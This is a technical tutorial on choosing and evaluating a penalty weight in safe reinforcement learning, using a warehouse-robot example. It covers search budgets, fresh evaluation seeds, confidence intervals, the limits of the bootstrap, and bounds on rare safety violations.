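A grid suits a single weight, but it grows quickly when other settings have to be tuned too. Three values for each of seven settings make 2,187 combinations (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*). Random search draws every setting at random in each trial, so nine trials test nine different penalty weights, whereas a three-by-three grid tests only three.

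Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Successive halving starts many short training runs, drops the worst, and continues the rest for longer.

An automatic search needs a single score to maximise, and the penalised objective is unsuitable because it favours light weights. One alternative is to score a candidate by its return if its cost is within the limit, and otherwise by minus the excess cost. The warehouse robot's five weights would then score −23, −6, 24.6, 23.4 and 16. With one run per weight, however, λ = 0.2 has a 27% chance of exceeding the limit and scoring below zero. Modelling return and cost separately avoids this jump in the score.

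Seed noise affects these methods at different points. In grid and random search, it doesn't affect which values are tried, but it can make a mediocre value look best at the end. Bayesian optimisation usually uses expected improvement, which compares each possible trial with the best result so far, so one lucky run can keep the search near a poor setting. Noise-aware versions average over what the true results might have been. Successive halving can drop a good candidate after one slow start.

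Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, compared these methods with a budget of 100 trainings per search, on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a pendulum. They retrained each search's final choice with 20 seeds and repeated the searches 40 times on the first task and 15 times on the second. Higher rewards are better:

| Search method | Pole on a cart | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
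| Random search, 1 run per setting | 139.1 | −449.3 |
| Random search, 3 runs per setting | 123.0 | −490.2 |
| Random search, 5 runs per setting | 105.7 | −444.6 |
| Successive halving | 134.4 | −472.6 |
| Expected improvement, 1 run per setting | 148.5 | −467.5 |
| Expected improvement, 3 runs per setting | 151.9 | −436.9 |
| Noise-aware Bayesian optimisation | 158.3 | −387.3 |

The noise-aware method did best on both tasks. Hertel and colleagues conclude that repeating settings doesn't help, but in the pendulum averages five runs per setting slightly beat one. Their search ranges were very wide and included many poor settings, so trying more settings helped a lot. A team that has already narrowed the range for a single weight has less to gain from trying extra values.

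Stopping candidates early is riskier when the criterion is cost. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit. Three of the four safety methods they tracked exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end. A rule that dropped candidates for high cost halfway through could have removed all three. These methods adjust their penalties during training, so a fixed weight may behave differently. Still, a team should look at a few complete cost curves before stopping any runs early.

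Early stopping by return has a better record. Eimer and colleagues tested DEHB on three video games. DEHB drops weak candidates after partial training, and with 64 runs it ranked ahead of hand-tuned settings that had taken 810 runs to find.

### Splitting a budget of 100 runs

Suppose the warehouse team can afford 100 trainings in all. It could try 25 weights with four seeds each, ten weights with ten seeds, or five weights with ten seeds and keep 50 runs to confirm the choice. The table uses the range from 0.05 to 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5 for cost:

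| Plan | Ratio between neighbours | Change in mean cost per step, between 0.1 and 0.2 | 95% interval for each mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 weights × 4 seeds | 1.12 | 1.5 | ± 8.0 |
| 10 weights × 10 seeds | 1.36 | 4 | ± 3.6 |
| 5 weights × 10 seeds, then 50 runs | 2 | 9 | ± 3.6, then ± 1.4 |

With 25 weights, the confidence intervals are far too wide to rank neighbouring weights, and luck will probably account for much of the best-looking weight's apparent advantage. The grid is still good for finding the shape of the curve, because all 100 runs help to fit a smooth line and the weights are close enough together that a sudden drop is unlikely to be missed.

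Running ten weights with ten seeds each gives a well-measured curve but leaves no runs to check the chosen weight. Testing only five weights gives a coarser curve, but leaves 50 fresh runs that can settle whether the chosen weight is safe on average. If 50 new runs at λ = 0.2 again averaged 22, the upper end of the interval for mean cost would drop from 25.6 to 23.4, below the limit. A team undecided between two weights could give each 25 new runs, with intervals of about ± 2.1.

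For a single weight with a bracketed range, this last plan is usually the best of the three. It also fits the largest body of evidence on how much results vary across settings and seeds. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies from recorded data with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Results varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of the combinations they compared, but among the best quarter of settings, the two were about equal. Early in a search, trying another value is therefore more useful than running another seed, but this advantage disappears among the best values.

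Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Their algorithms had several settings to tune at once, so a search over one weight should need fewer.

### Why the confirmation runs need fresh seeds

The 50 confirmation runs are only useful if they use seeds that played no part in the choice. Eimer and colleagues showed how misleading the tuning seeds can be. They tuned a standard training method on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing itself up, and scored each candidate by its average over 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds. They then retrained the winning settings on ten new seeds. Lower scores are better here:

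| Tuning seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 | 156.0 | 464.8 |

DEHB beat random search on the tuning seeds in three of the four rows. On new seeds, it did much worse than random search in all four, and its scores were up to six times as high as on the tuning seeds. Using more tuning seeds brought random search's two scores closer together, but DEHB still did poorly on new seeds. On a second task, results on new seeds sometimes got worse when the number of tuning seeds went from three to five. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. Each figure in the table is an average over only five searches, with a large spread, so the size of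 the gaps is uncertain.

Later work suggests that such failures are common enough to plan for, but not the norm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of searches in supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples. In about 60% of searches, the final choice did at least as well on new data as every setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried. These figures exclude searches in which tuning hardly improved anything. Reinforcement learning is noisier, so its failure rate could well be higher.

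Measuring the chosen weight again with fresh seeds corrects the estimate of its performance, but doesn't reveal whether another weight would have been better. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which settings were picked with either 3 or 100 seeds and then measured with 250. Conclusions varied more when settings were picked with 3 seeds, even though the final measurement was just as precise. If a team picks λ = 0.4 by bad luck when 0.2 is better, fresh runs of 0.4 will measure its performance accurately but won't expose the mistake.

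Keeping the tuning and evaluation seeds apart takes one line of code. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to every tuning seed so that none matches an evaluation seed. *Best Practices*, a guide from the research group AutoML.org, recommends choosing both sets of seeds before the search, fixing the budget in advance, and reporting only the results of retraining on the test seeds. The test scenarios should be separate too, so if the simulator generates warehouse layouts at random, the confirmation runs need new layouts. If the chosen weight then fails the cost requirement, the team can move to the next heavier one, but it needs to confirm that weight on another set of unused seeds.

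### Settings to retune along with the weight

A sweep over λ holds every other training setting fixed, and a poor value for one of those can matter more than the weight. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of several safety methods one at a time, with three seeds each. These are the results for a standard method with an adaptive weight on the block-pushing task:

| Setting changed | Return before | Return after | Cost after |
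|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range, 0.3 to 0.1 | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| Entropy bonus, 0.005 to 0.02 | 25.3 | 70.1 | 25.0 |
| Policy learning rate, 0.0005 to 0.001 | 25.3 | 51.4 | 25.1 |
| Learning rate of the penalty weight, 3 to 10 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 25.1 |
| Learning rate of the penalty weight, 3 to 30 | 32.1 | 23.7 | 24.9 |

The clip range limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions. Neither relates to safety. The starting returns differ because the runs for the penalty weight's learning rate were longer.

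Lowering the clip range more than tripled return at the same cost. The new return also exceeded the 64.5 achieved without a penalty at the default clip range. Anyone who kept the default would have blamed the safety requirement for lost return that was mostly due to the training procedure.

Across the three tasks in the sweep, the safety-specific settings of most methods changed return by at most a factor of about 2.5. The exception was a method that gives the policy a running safety budget. On the navigation task, one value of its budget setting left cost at 99.8, and another reduced cost to 0.2 but also lowered return to −0.6.

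Cost hardly moved in the table because the adaptive weight held it near 25. A fixed weight doesn't adjust to correct cost, so a better clip range could change cost as well as return, which would make every earlier cost measurement out of date. The team should therefore tune the general settings first. It can do this at a middle weight, then sweep λ, and then recheck the most influential settings at the chosen weight and its two neighbours.

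The clip range, the entropy bonus and the learning rate are good candidates for this check. A heavier weight makes the penalised rewards larger, so an unchanged entropy bonus has less influence unless the training procedure normalises the rewards. Omi and colleagues and Eimer and colleagues both found that the settings that matter most vary from task to task. Eimer and colleagues also examined combinations of settings on two tasks and saw almost no complex interactions, which gives some support for retuning one setting at a time.

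The weights on other reward terms need the same attention. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a driving policy with weights of 0.8 on safety, 0.2 on progress and 0.2 on terms that help stabilise the car. The policy avoided a collision and recovered from a skid in 81.8% of tests. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, probably because the policy became too cautious to recover. Of the three changes tested, halving the stabilising weight lowered the success rate the most.

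### Reading the curve

The most useful plot has λ on a logarithmic axis, separate panels for return and cost, a line at the cost limit, and a dot for every run. With ideal training, neither curve can rise as the weight increases. Let policy 1 be the best one at weight λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a heavier weight λ₂. Each scores at least as high as the other on its own objective:

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

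R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

If we add the two lines and cancel the returns, we get (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₁ ≥ C₂. The first line then implies that R₁ ≥ R₂. Any rise in a measured curve therefore comes from noise, from training that did not find the best policy, or from a difference between training and test conditions.

**Plateaus.** The warehouse robot's return falls by only 1.2 between weights of 0.2 and 0.4, but by 7.4 between 0.4 and 0.8. A plateau within the cost limit is useful because a moderate error in the weight does little harm. But a curve can also be flat because the policy would meet the limit without the penalty. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks at the easiest level, policies trained without a penalty stayed within the limit.

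Normalisation can also flatten a curve. Some training procedures collect a group of attempts at the same task, subtract the group's mean reward, and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth causes a violation and earns −P. After normalisation, the eighth attempt scores −2.65 and the others score 0.38, whether P is 1 or 100.

*TAP* (2026) reports a test of this problem with penalties four or eight times larger than before. Most episodes with a hidden risk still ended in a violation, and the agent still rarely checked before acting. When return also varies within a group, the weight keeps some influence, but that influence shrinks as the penalty comes to dominate.

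**Cliffs.** *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clear example, although its penalty enforces consistency in the learned value estimates rather than safety. The figures are success rates in percent, with standard deviations over eight seeds:

| Task | Weight 1 | Weight 2.5 | Weight 10 | Weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 93.8 ± 2.7 | 92.5 ± 3.1 | 13.0 ± 26.2 | 0.2 ± 0.7 |
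| Scene | 71.5 ± 8.8 | 93.2 ± 3.2 | 10.2 ± 2.9 | 6.2 ± 5.0 |
| Puzzle | 59.5 ± 15.5 | 93.0 ± 7.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

A weight of 2.5 is the only one that works on all three tasks, but the next value tested is 10, and performance could drop sharply anywhere between them. A few runs at 4 and 6 would show how much margin there is. The maze result at 10 is also typical of the edge of a sharp drop. Its standard deviation is twice the mean, which suggests that most seeds failed and one or two partly succeeded. One seed at 75% and seven at about 4% would give nearly the same figures. Near a sharp drop, the individual runs are therefore worth checking as well as the mean.

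If the best weight is the smallest or largest one tested, the true best may lie outside the grid. The in-context sweep from 0.3 to 1000 had this problem on a task with a simulated car. The experimenters wanted the weight with the lowest violation rate among those whose return was not clearly below the unpenalised level. No weight qualified, so they used 0.3, whose return came closest. Since 0.3 was the smallest weight in the grid, 0.1 and 0.03 were the obvious next ones to try.

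*TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, has a similar gap. It tested weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The two largest often destabilised training, and a weight of zero raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43. It used 0.1, the smallest nonzero weight in the grid and only half the weight at which instability appeared.

In searches over many settings, Omi and colleagues count how often a trial has at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range. If this happens much more often among the best tenth of trials than among all trials, the ranges are too narrow. In their own searches, the median difference between the two rates was 0.1 percentage points.

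Where the curve is not monotone, the bump or dip may be noise, so the first remedy is to run more seeds there and at the neighbouring values. On the pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues tried three values of one gain in an adaptive controller, with three seeds each, and the returns were 38.2, 20.8 and 36.3. With so few seeds, the dip could easily be chance, but the middle value was their default, and its return over ten seeds in the main experiment was only 17.2. The low point therefore seems real, and the two high neighbours need more runs.

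If a dip persists with more seeds, training is probably missing better policies, as it did in the middle of the SafeLife sweep. Choosing a weight on either side of the dip avoids the symptom, but changing the training procedure may help more.

### Measuring sensitivity across tasks

A team with several warehouses also needs to know whether one weight works for all of them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures how much performance depends on tuning each task separately. It first puts all tasks on a common scale using the normalised score (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅), where p is the mean performance of a setting on a task, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task.

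Sensitivity is the average score when each task gets its own best setting, minus the average score of the best single setting for all tasks. Here is a calculation for two tasks and three weights:

| | Light weight | Medium weight | Heavy weight | Best for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Task B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.9 |

Tuning the weight separately for each task gives 0.9 on average, and the best shared weight gives 0.7, so the sensitivity, which is the performance lost by using one weight for both tasks, is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. For a penalty weight, the performance measure has to account for the cost limit. If it measured return alone, the lightest weight would tend to score best on every task, and the sensitivity would be close to zero.

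Sensitivity depends on the grid and the tasks. Removing the medium weight would leave a best shared average of 0.6 and raise sensitivity to 0.3. Adding a third task that scores 0.9 at every weight would instead lower sensitivity to 0.13. Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy tasks could make a method look less sensitive. The measure also doesn't capture how sharp the peak is within one task, since it is always zero for a single task.

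The main experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, on five simulated robots. It covered 625 combinations of four settings, with 200 runs each, for PPO and several variants that normalise some part of the training data. All three ways of normalising the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice) raised sensitivity as well as tuned performance, and for two of them sensitivity rose more than performance. This runs against many practitioners' expectation that normalisation makes tuning easier. Normalising the observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the intervals were too wide to tell.

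None of these settings was a penalty weight, and the five robots are fairly similar, so the finding may not apply to every safety problem. It is still a good reason to repeat at least a coarse sweep of λ on each new task, even when the training software normalises its inputs.

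## Measuring each value: intervals over seeds and how many seeds to run

Each point on a sweep's curve is a mean over training runs, and its precision depends mostly on the number of runs. Testing a policy takes far fewer resources than training one, but extra test episodes can only partly make up for a shortage of runs.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Suppose the warehouse team tested each of its ten policies at λ = 0.2 on 100 episodes, and the cost of a single policy varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 20. If the team treated the 1,000 episode costs as independent measurements, the standard error of the mean cost would be about 0.65 and the 95% confidence interval would run from 20.7 to 23.3, well below the limit of 25. The interval computed from the ten run averages was 18.4 to 25.6.

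The narrow interval describes how these ten policies would perform on new episodes. Someone choosing a penalty weight needs to know how future policies will perform, such as the one from next month's retraining, and the team has seen only ten of the policies this weight can produce.

A little algebra separates the two kinds of luck. Write the cost of episode j in run i as μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where μ is the mean over all the policies that training could produce, bᵢ is the distance of policy i's own mean from μ, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of one episode. Call the variances of the last two terms σ_b² and σ_e². Averaging m episodes of one policy divides the episode variance by m but leaves bᵢ as it was, so a run's average has variance σ_b² + σ_e²/m. Averaging n independent runs divides all of this by n:

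Var(mean) = σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(n·m)

More episodes shrink only the second term. For the warehouse robot, the run averages have a standard deviation of 5, and its square, 25, must equal σ_b² + 400/100. So σ_b² is 21, and the true means of the policies differ with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of mean cost |
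|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.46 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.45 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

With ten runs, going from 100 to 1,000 episodes per run takes 9,000 extra episodes and lowers the standard error by 0.12. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 20 runs lowers it by 0.38.

The best number of test episodes per policy, m, depends on how much compute training takes. If one training run takes as much compute as K test episodes, m = √K × σ_e/σ_b gives the smallest standard error for a fixed compute budget. With K = 10,000, m is about 440, so it is worth running a few hundred test episodes per policy here, but not many thousands.

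The standard deviation of the per-run averages gives a correct interval without separate estimates of the two variances, because it already includes the episode noise that remains after averaging.

Pooling episodes can also hide how failures are distributed across policies. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control the lights on a simulated road where one pattern of light changes permanently worsens congestion. They used 50 seeds per method and 50 test episodes per seed. One standard agent, which saw the last four observations, triggered the harmful pattern in 41.3% of its 2,500 episodes, but only 24% of its seeds triggered it in most of their episodes. The 24% figure is based on each seed's results smoothed over recent checkpoints.

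If the 2,500 episodes were independent, the 41.3% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If each policy either always triggered the pattern or never did, the margin would be about 14 points. Corazza and colleagues compute their intervals from whole seeds, so they don't have to choose between these assumptions.

They tested every policy on the same 50 episodes, which makes comparisons fairer, but an interval over seeds then does not reflect the possibility that those 50 were unusually easy. Results also depended on when training stopped. On a second task, which required completing a sequence of gene treatments, 39 of the same agent's 50 policies fell from completing the sequence in at least 90% of episodes to 20% or less at some point in the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. When training is this unstable, a team has to test the exact checkpoint it intends to install.

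### The t interval

At λ = 0.2, the warehouse robot's mean return is 24.6 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3. The 95% interval is

24.6 ± 2.262 × 3 / √10 = 24.6 ± 2.15

or about 22.5 to 26.7.

The multiplier would be 1.96 for any number of runs if the team knew the true standard deviation, but the team has to estimate it from the same few runs, and the estimate is often too low. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, simulated this for normally distributed results. With five runs, the estimate was 6% too low on average, and a moderately unlucky sample made it 40% too low. The t distribution allows for this error by using a larger multiplier when there are fewer runs.

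Using 1.96 anyway makes the interval too narrow. With three runs of normal data, the share of intervals that contain the true mean has a simple formula, 1.96 / √(2 + 1.96²) = 0.81. The table gives this share, called the coverage, for other numbers of runs, along with the correct margin for the robot's return:

| Runs | Correct multiplier | Margin for return (standard deviation 3) | Coverage if 1.96 is used |
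|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ± 26.95 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 7.45 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 3.72 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 2.15 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 1.40 | 94% |

The mistake is easy to find in current work. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) warns that results vary a lot between runs, especially with few seeds, but uses 1.96 as the multiplier for its intervals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula with the t multiplier. A reader who knows the number of seeds can correct an interval computed with 1.96 by multiplying its width by 2.2 for three seeds, 1.4 for five or 1.15 for ten.

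The t interval still assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped across runs, but they often aren't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports 100 runs of one method on each of 26 Atari games. On most games, the scores were skewed, had a long tail or formed separate clusters.

When results across seeds form clusters, the mean may not be worth estimating. Tetteh and Fleming's five driving policies, four with costs near 200 and one at 17, have a mean cost of 176 and a t interval from 62 to 291. Neither the mean nor the interval shows this split, so a team should publish the individual results next to any interval.

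### The bootstrap and its trouble with few seeds

The bootstrap is a way to compute an interval without assuming a bell curve. It uses the measured runs as a stand-in for all the runs that could have happened. For the ten costs at λ = 0.2 (15, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 27 and 31), it works like this:

1. Draw ten costs at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw. Some costs will appear more than once and others not at all, for example 15, 17, 17, 21, 22, 22, 24, 27, 31, 31.
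2. Average the ten draws, which gives 22.7 in this example.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 10,000 times.
4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The bootstrap interval is about 19.1 to 25.0, compared with 18.4 to 25.6 from the t formula. It is narrower for two reasons. Resampling cannot produce a cost below 15 or above 31, although an eleventh run might well fall outside that range, and the procedure makes no allowance for the chance that the sample is unusually tight. Here, the t interval extends past the cost limit and the bootstrap interval does not.

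With three runs, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely bootstrap resamples. One of them contains the lowest result three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off from each tail, so the interval runs from the lowest of the three results to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% for a symmetric distribution. The nominal 95% interval therefore has 75% coverage.

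Colas and colleagues found the same in experiments with real training runs. They took 42 runs of a single method, repeatedly drew two random groups of equal size, and tested whether the groups differed. Any detected difference was a false alarm, because both groups came from the same method. The tests should have given false alarms 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave them about 10% of the time, while a test based on the t distribution stayed closer to 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

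Agarwal and colleagues checked coverage by treating 200 runs of one method per game as the truth and drawing 10,000 smaller sets from them. For the mean score on a single game, bootstrap intervals needed 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and on many games they still fell short with 30. Intervals for the average over all 26 games needed only five to ten runs per game, because the resampling had 26 times as many results to draw on.

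*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap because it is often more robust when results are skewed, particularly for comparing totals over many tasks. The coverage experiments support that advice for large benchmarks. A team with one warehouse and ten runs has no other tasks to pool, so it is better off with the t interval and a plot of every run.

### Why the interquartile mean is wrong for safety

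Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean with the interquartile mean, now a common summary in reinforcement learning. It is the average of the results that remain after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. They proposed it for ranking methods over a set of games, where one game with an enormous score can dominate the mean, and the median doesn't change even if a method scores zero on nearly half of the games. The interquartile mean avoids both problems, and it gave much narrower intervals than the median.

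When choosing a penalty weight, however, the interquartile mean can hide dangerous policies. A quarter of the robot's ten runs, rounded down, is two, so the interquartile mean of cost drops the two lowest values (15 and 17) and the two highest (27 and 31) and averages the other six, which gives 21.7. If the two worst policies had costs of 300 each instead of 27 and 31, the ordinary mean would jump from 22 to 76.2, but the interquartile mean would still be 21.7.

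A policy with a cost of 300 is a real product of the training recipe, and the team could install it, so its result should not be discarded like a measurement error. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, prefer the mean for a similar reason. They argue that anyone who wants reliable methods needs a measure that includes the worst results.

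A team worried about bad policies can average only the worst quarter of its runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this measure for tracking progress on the hardest tasks. For the robot, the three highest costs, 26, 27 and 31, average 28. If costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5, the worst quarter of all policies would average 28.4. But ten runs supply only two or three values for this average, so it needs many more runs than the mean for the same precision.

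The interquartile mean is less objectionable for return, once the team has dealt with safety separately. But trimming would still hide a policy that delivers hardly any goods, a failure that warehouse staff would notice.

### Counting rare violations

Some safety requirements concern counts, such as how many trained policies exceed the limit or how many episodes contain an accident. The usual standard error for a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless when the count is zero, because it gives a margin of zero no matter how few runs there were.

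The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Three of the robot's ten policies at λ = 0.2 exceeded the limit. The lower end of the 95% interval is 6.7%, the failure rate at which three or more failures in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval is a close approximation. With p as the observed share and z = 1.96, it is

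(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three failures in ten, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that, while the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually wider than necessary. Corazza and colleagues use the Wilson interval for the share of seeds that trigger the harmful traffic pattern in most of their episodes. With their method, none of the 50 seeds did, which gives an interval from 0% to 7.1%, but 2.8% of the method's test episodes still triggered the pattern.

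When there are no failures at all, the calculation fits on one line. If each policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n policies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten policies, this is 26%. A team that trains ten policies and finds all ten safe has therefore not ruled out that one in four future policies will be unsafe. To get the bound below 5%, it needs 59 policies without a failure. For large n, the formula is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. (These bounds are one-sided, because the team is only asking how bad the failure rate could be. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval for no failures in ten is 31%.)

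Even 59 runs may not be enough to show that an acceptable weight meets the requirement. At λ = 0.4, the bell-curve estimate was that 4% of policies exceed the limit, which satisfies a requirement of at most 5%. But the chance that 59 such policies all pass is 0.96⁵⁹, or about 9%. A weight has to be much safer than the requirement to be likely to pass a test of this size.

Assuming that costs follow a bell curve makes better use of each run, because it distinguishes a cost of 24 from a cost of 10. But with ten runs at λ = 0.4, a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of policies with costs above 25 is still about 23%, even if the bell curve is exactly right.

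#### Episodes without a violation

Counting episodes instead of policies can overstate the evidence, because episodes from the same policy tend to go well or badly together. Suppose the team also watches for contact between the robot and a worker, and sees none in 1,000 episodes, 100 from each of ten policies. The rule of three would put the accident rate below 0.3% per episode, but it assumes independent episodes, and these carry less information than 1,000 independent ones.

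Let ρ be the correlation between two episodes of the same policy, which equals σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²). The variance formula then becomes the variance for n·m independent episodes multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For the robot's cost, ρ is 21/421, or about 0.05. If accidents have the same correlation, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 1,000 / 5.95 = 168 independent ones.

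| Correlation within a policy | Equivalent independent episodes | Upper bound on accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Further testing of the same ten policies can't raise the equivalent number above n/ρ, which is 200 for a correlation of 0.05.

The team cannot estimate ρ from a test without accidents, so it has to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps from lighter weights where accidents did occur. The correlation could be high if a few bad policies cause nearly all the accidents, so a cautious team would work out the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table. If the team intends to install only one of the ten policies, it can avoid the problem by testing that policy alone, since that policy's episodes are independent evidence about its accident rate.

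### Why published advice ranges from ten seeds to thousands

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their benchmark after a study with 20 seeds. They trained eight methods on the easiest level of eight tasks and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They judged the gains after that to be small.

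Much of the interval's early narrowing probably comes from the t multiplier, which falls from 12.7 with two runs to 2.8 with five, whatever the task. Going from five runs to ten still reduces the expected half-width by about 40%, which can matter when the measured cost is near its limit.

The averages also combine tasks with very different interval widths. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three other tasks, including block pushing. For a mean cost of 22, the margins would be ± 1.1 and ± 6.6, and only the first would keep the whole interval below 25. The hardest tasks still had half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

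Using few seeds can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. On block pushing and on a reaching task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and the experimenters could not have told from those runs alone that the agreement was due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues arrived at much larger numbers. They ran five Atari methods 100 times on each of 26 games and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the results. The median score over the games was still quite uncertain with 50 runs, and they estimated that 50 to 100 were needed. When they artificially raised one method's scores, it took 25 runs for the median to show a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to show a 10% improvement.

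Jordan and colleagues had the most runs. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 benchmark studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds. With all tasks weighted equally, bootstrap intervals needed between 50 and 100 seeds to bring their failure rate down to the intended level, and they recommend at least 100. At 100 seeds, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

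Detecting a small improvement also takes many seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates that when results vary by 5 percentage points between seeds, establishing a gain of 2 points takes about 99 seeds per method.

These figures disagree much less once each is next to the question it answers:

| Source | Question | Seeds |
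|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | What is the mean of one method on one task, roughly? | 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | What is the median score over 26 games? | 50 to 100 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Is a gain of 2 points real? | 99 per method |
| Jordan and colleagues | Are the intervals for eight algorithms all correct at once? | 100 or more |
| Jordan and colleagues | Which of the eight algorithms is best overall? | Hundreds to thousands |

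A median over games depends on the scores of only one or two games in the middle of the ranking, so it wastes most of the data. Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be correct at the same time, which makes each interval wider, and some of their algorithms were nearly tied. In their experiments, well-separated algorithms took far fewer seeds to rank. They conclude that researchers should make weaker claims about rankings, since few can do enough runs to support strong ones.

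#### How many seeds the warehouse team needs

The warehouse team's first decision is easier than ranking eight algorithms. It has to place one mean cost above or below a fixed limit, and the number of runs depends on how far the mean is from the limit compared with the spread between runs. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval falls entirely on the correct side, the number is roughly

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / distance from the limit)²

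plus about two runs to allow for the t multiplier. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If the means and standard deviations in the team's table are the true ones, a fuller calculation gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Distance of mean cost from 25 | Standard deviation | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 24 |
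| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 49 runs, one fewer than the sweep with ten seeds at every weight. Almost half of them are at λ = 0.2, because ten seeds are too few near the limit and more than enough at the extremes.

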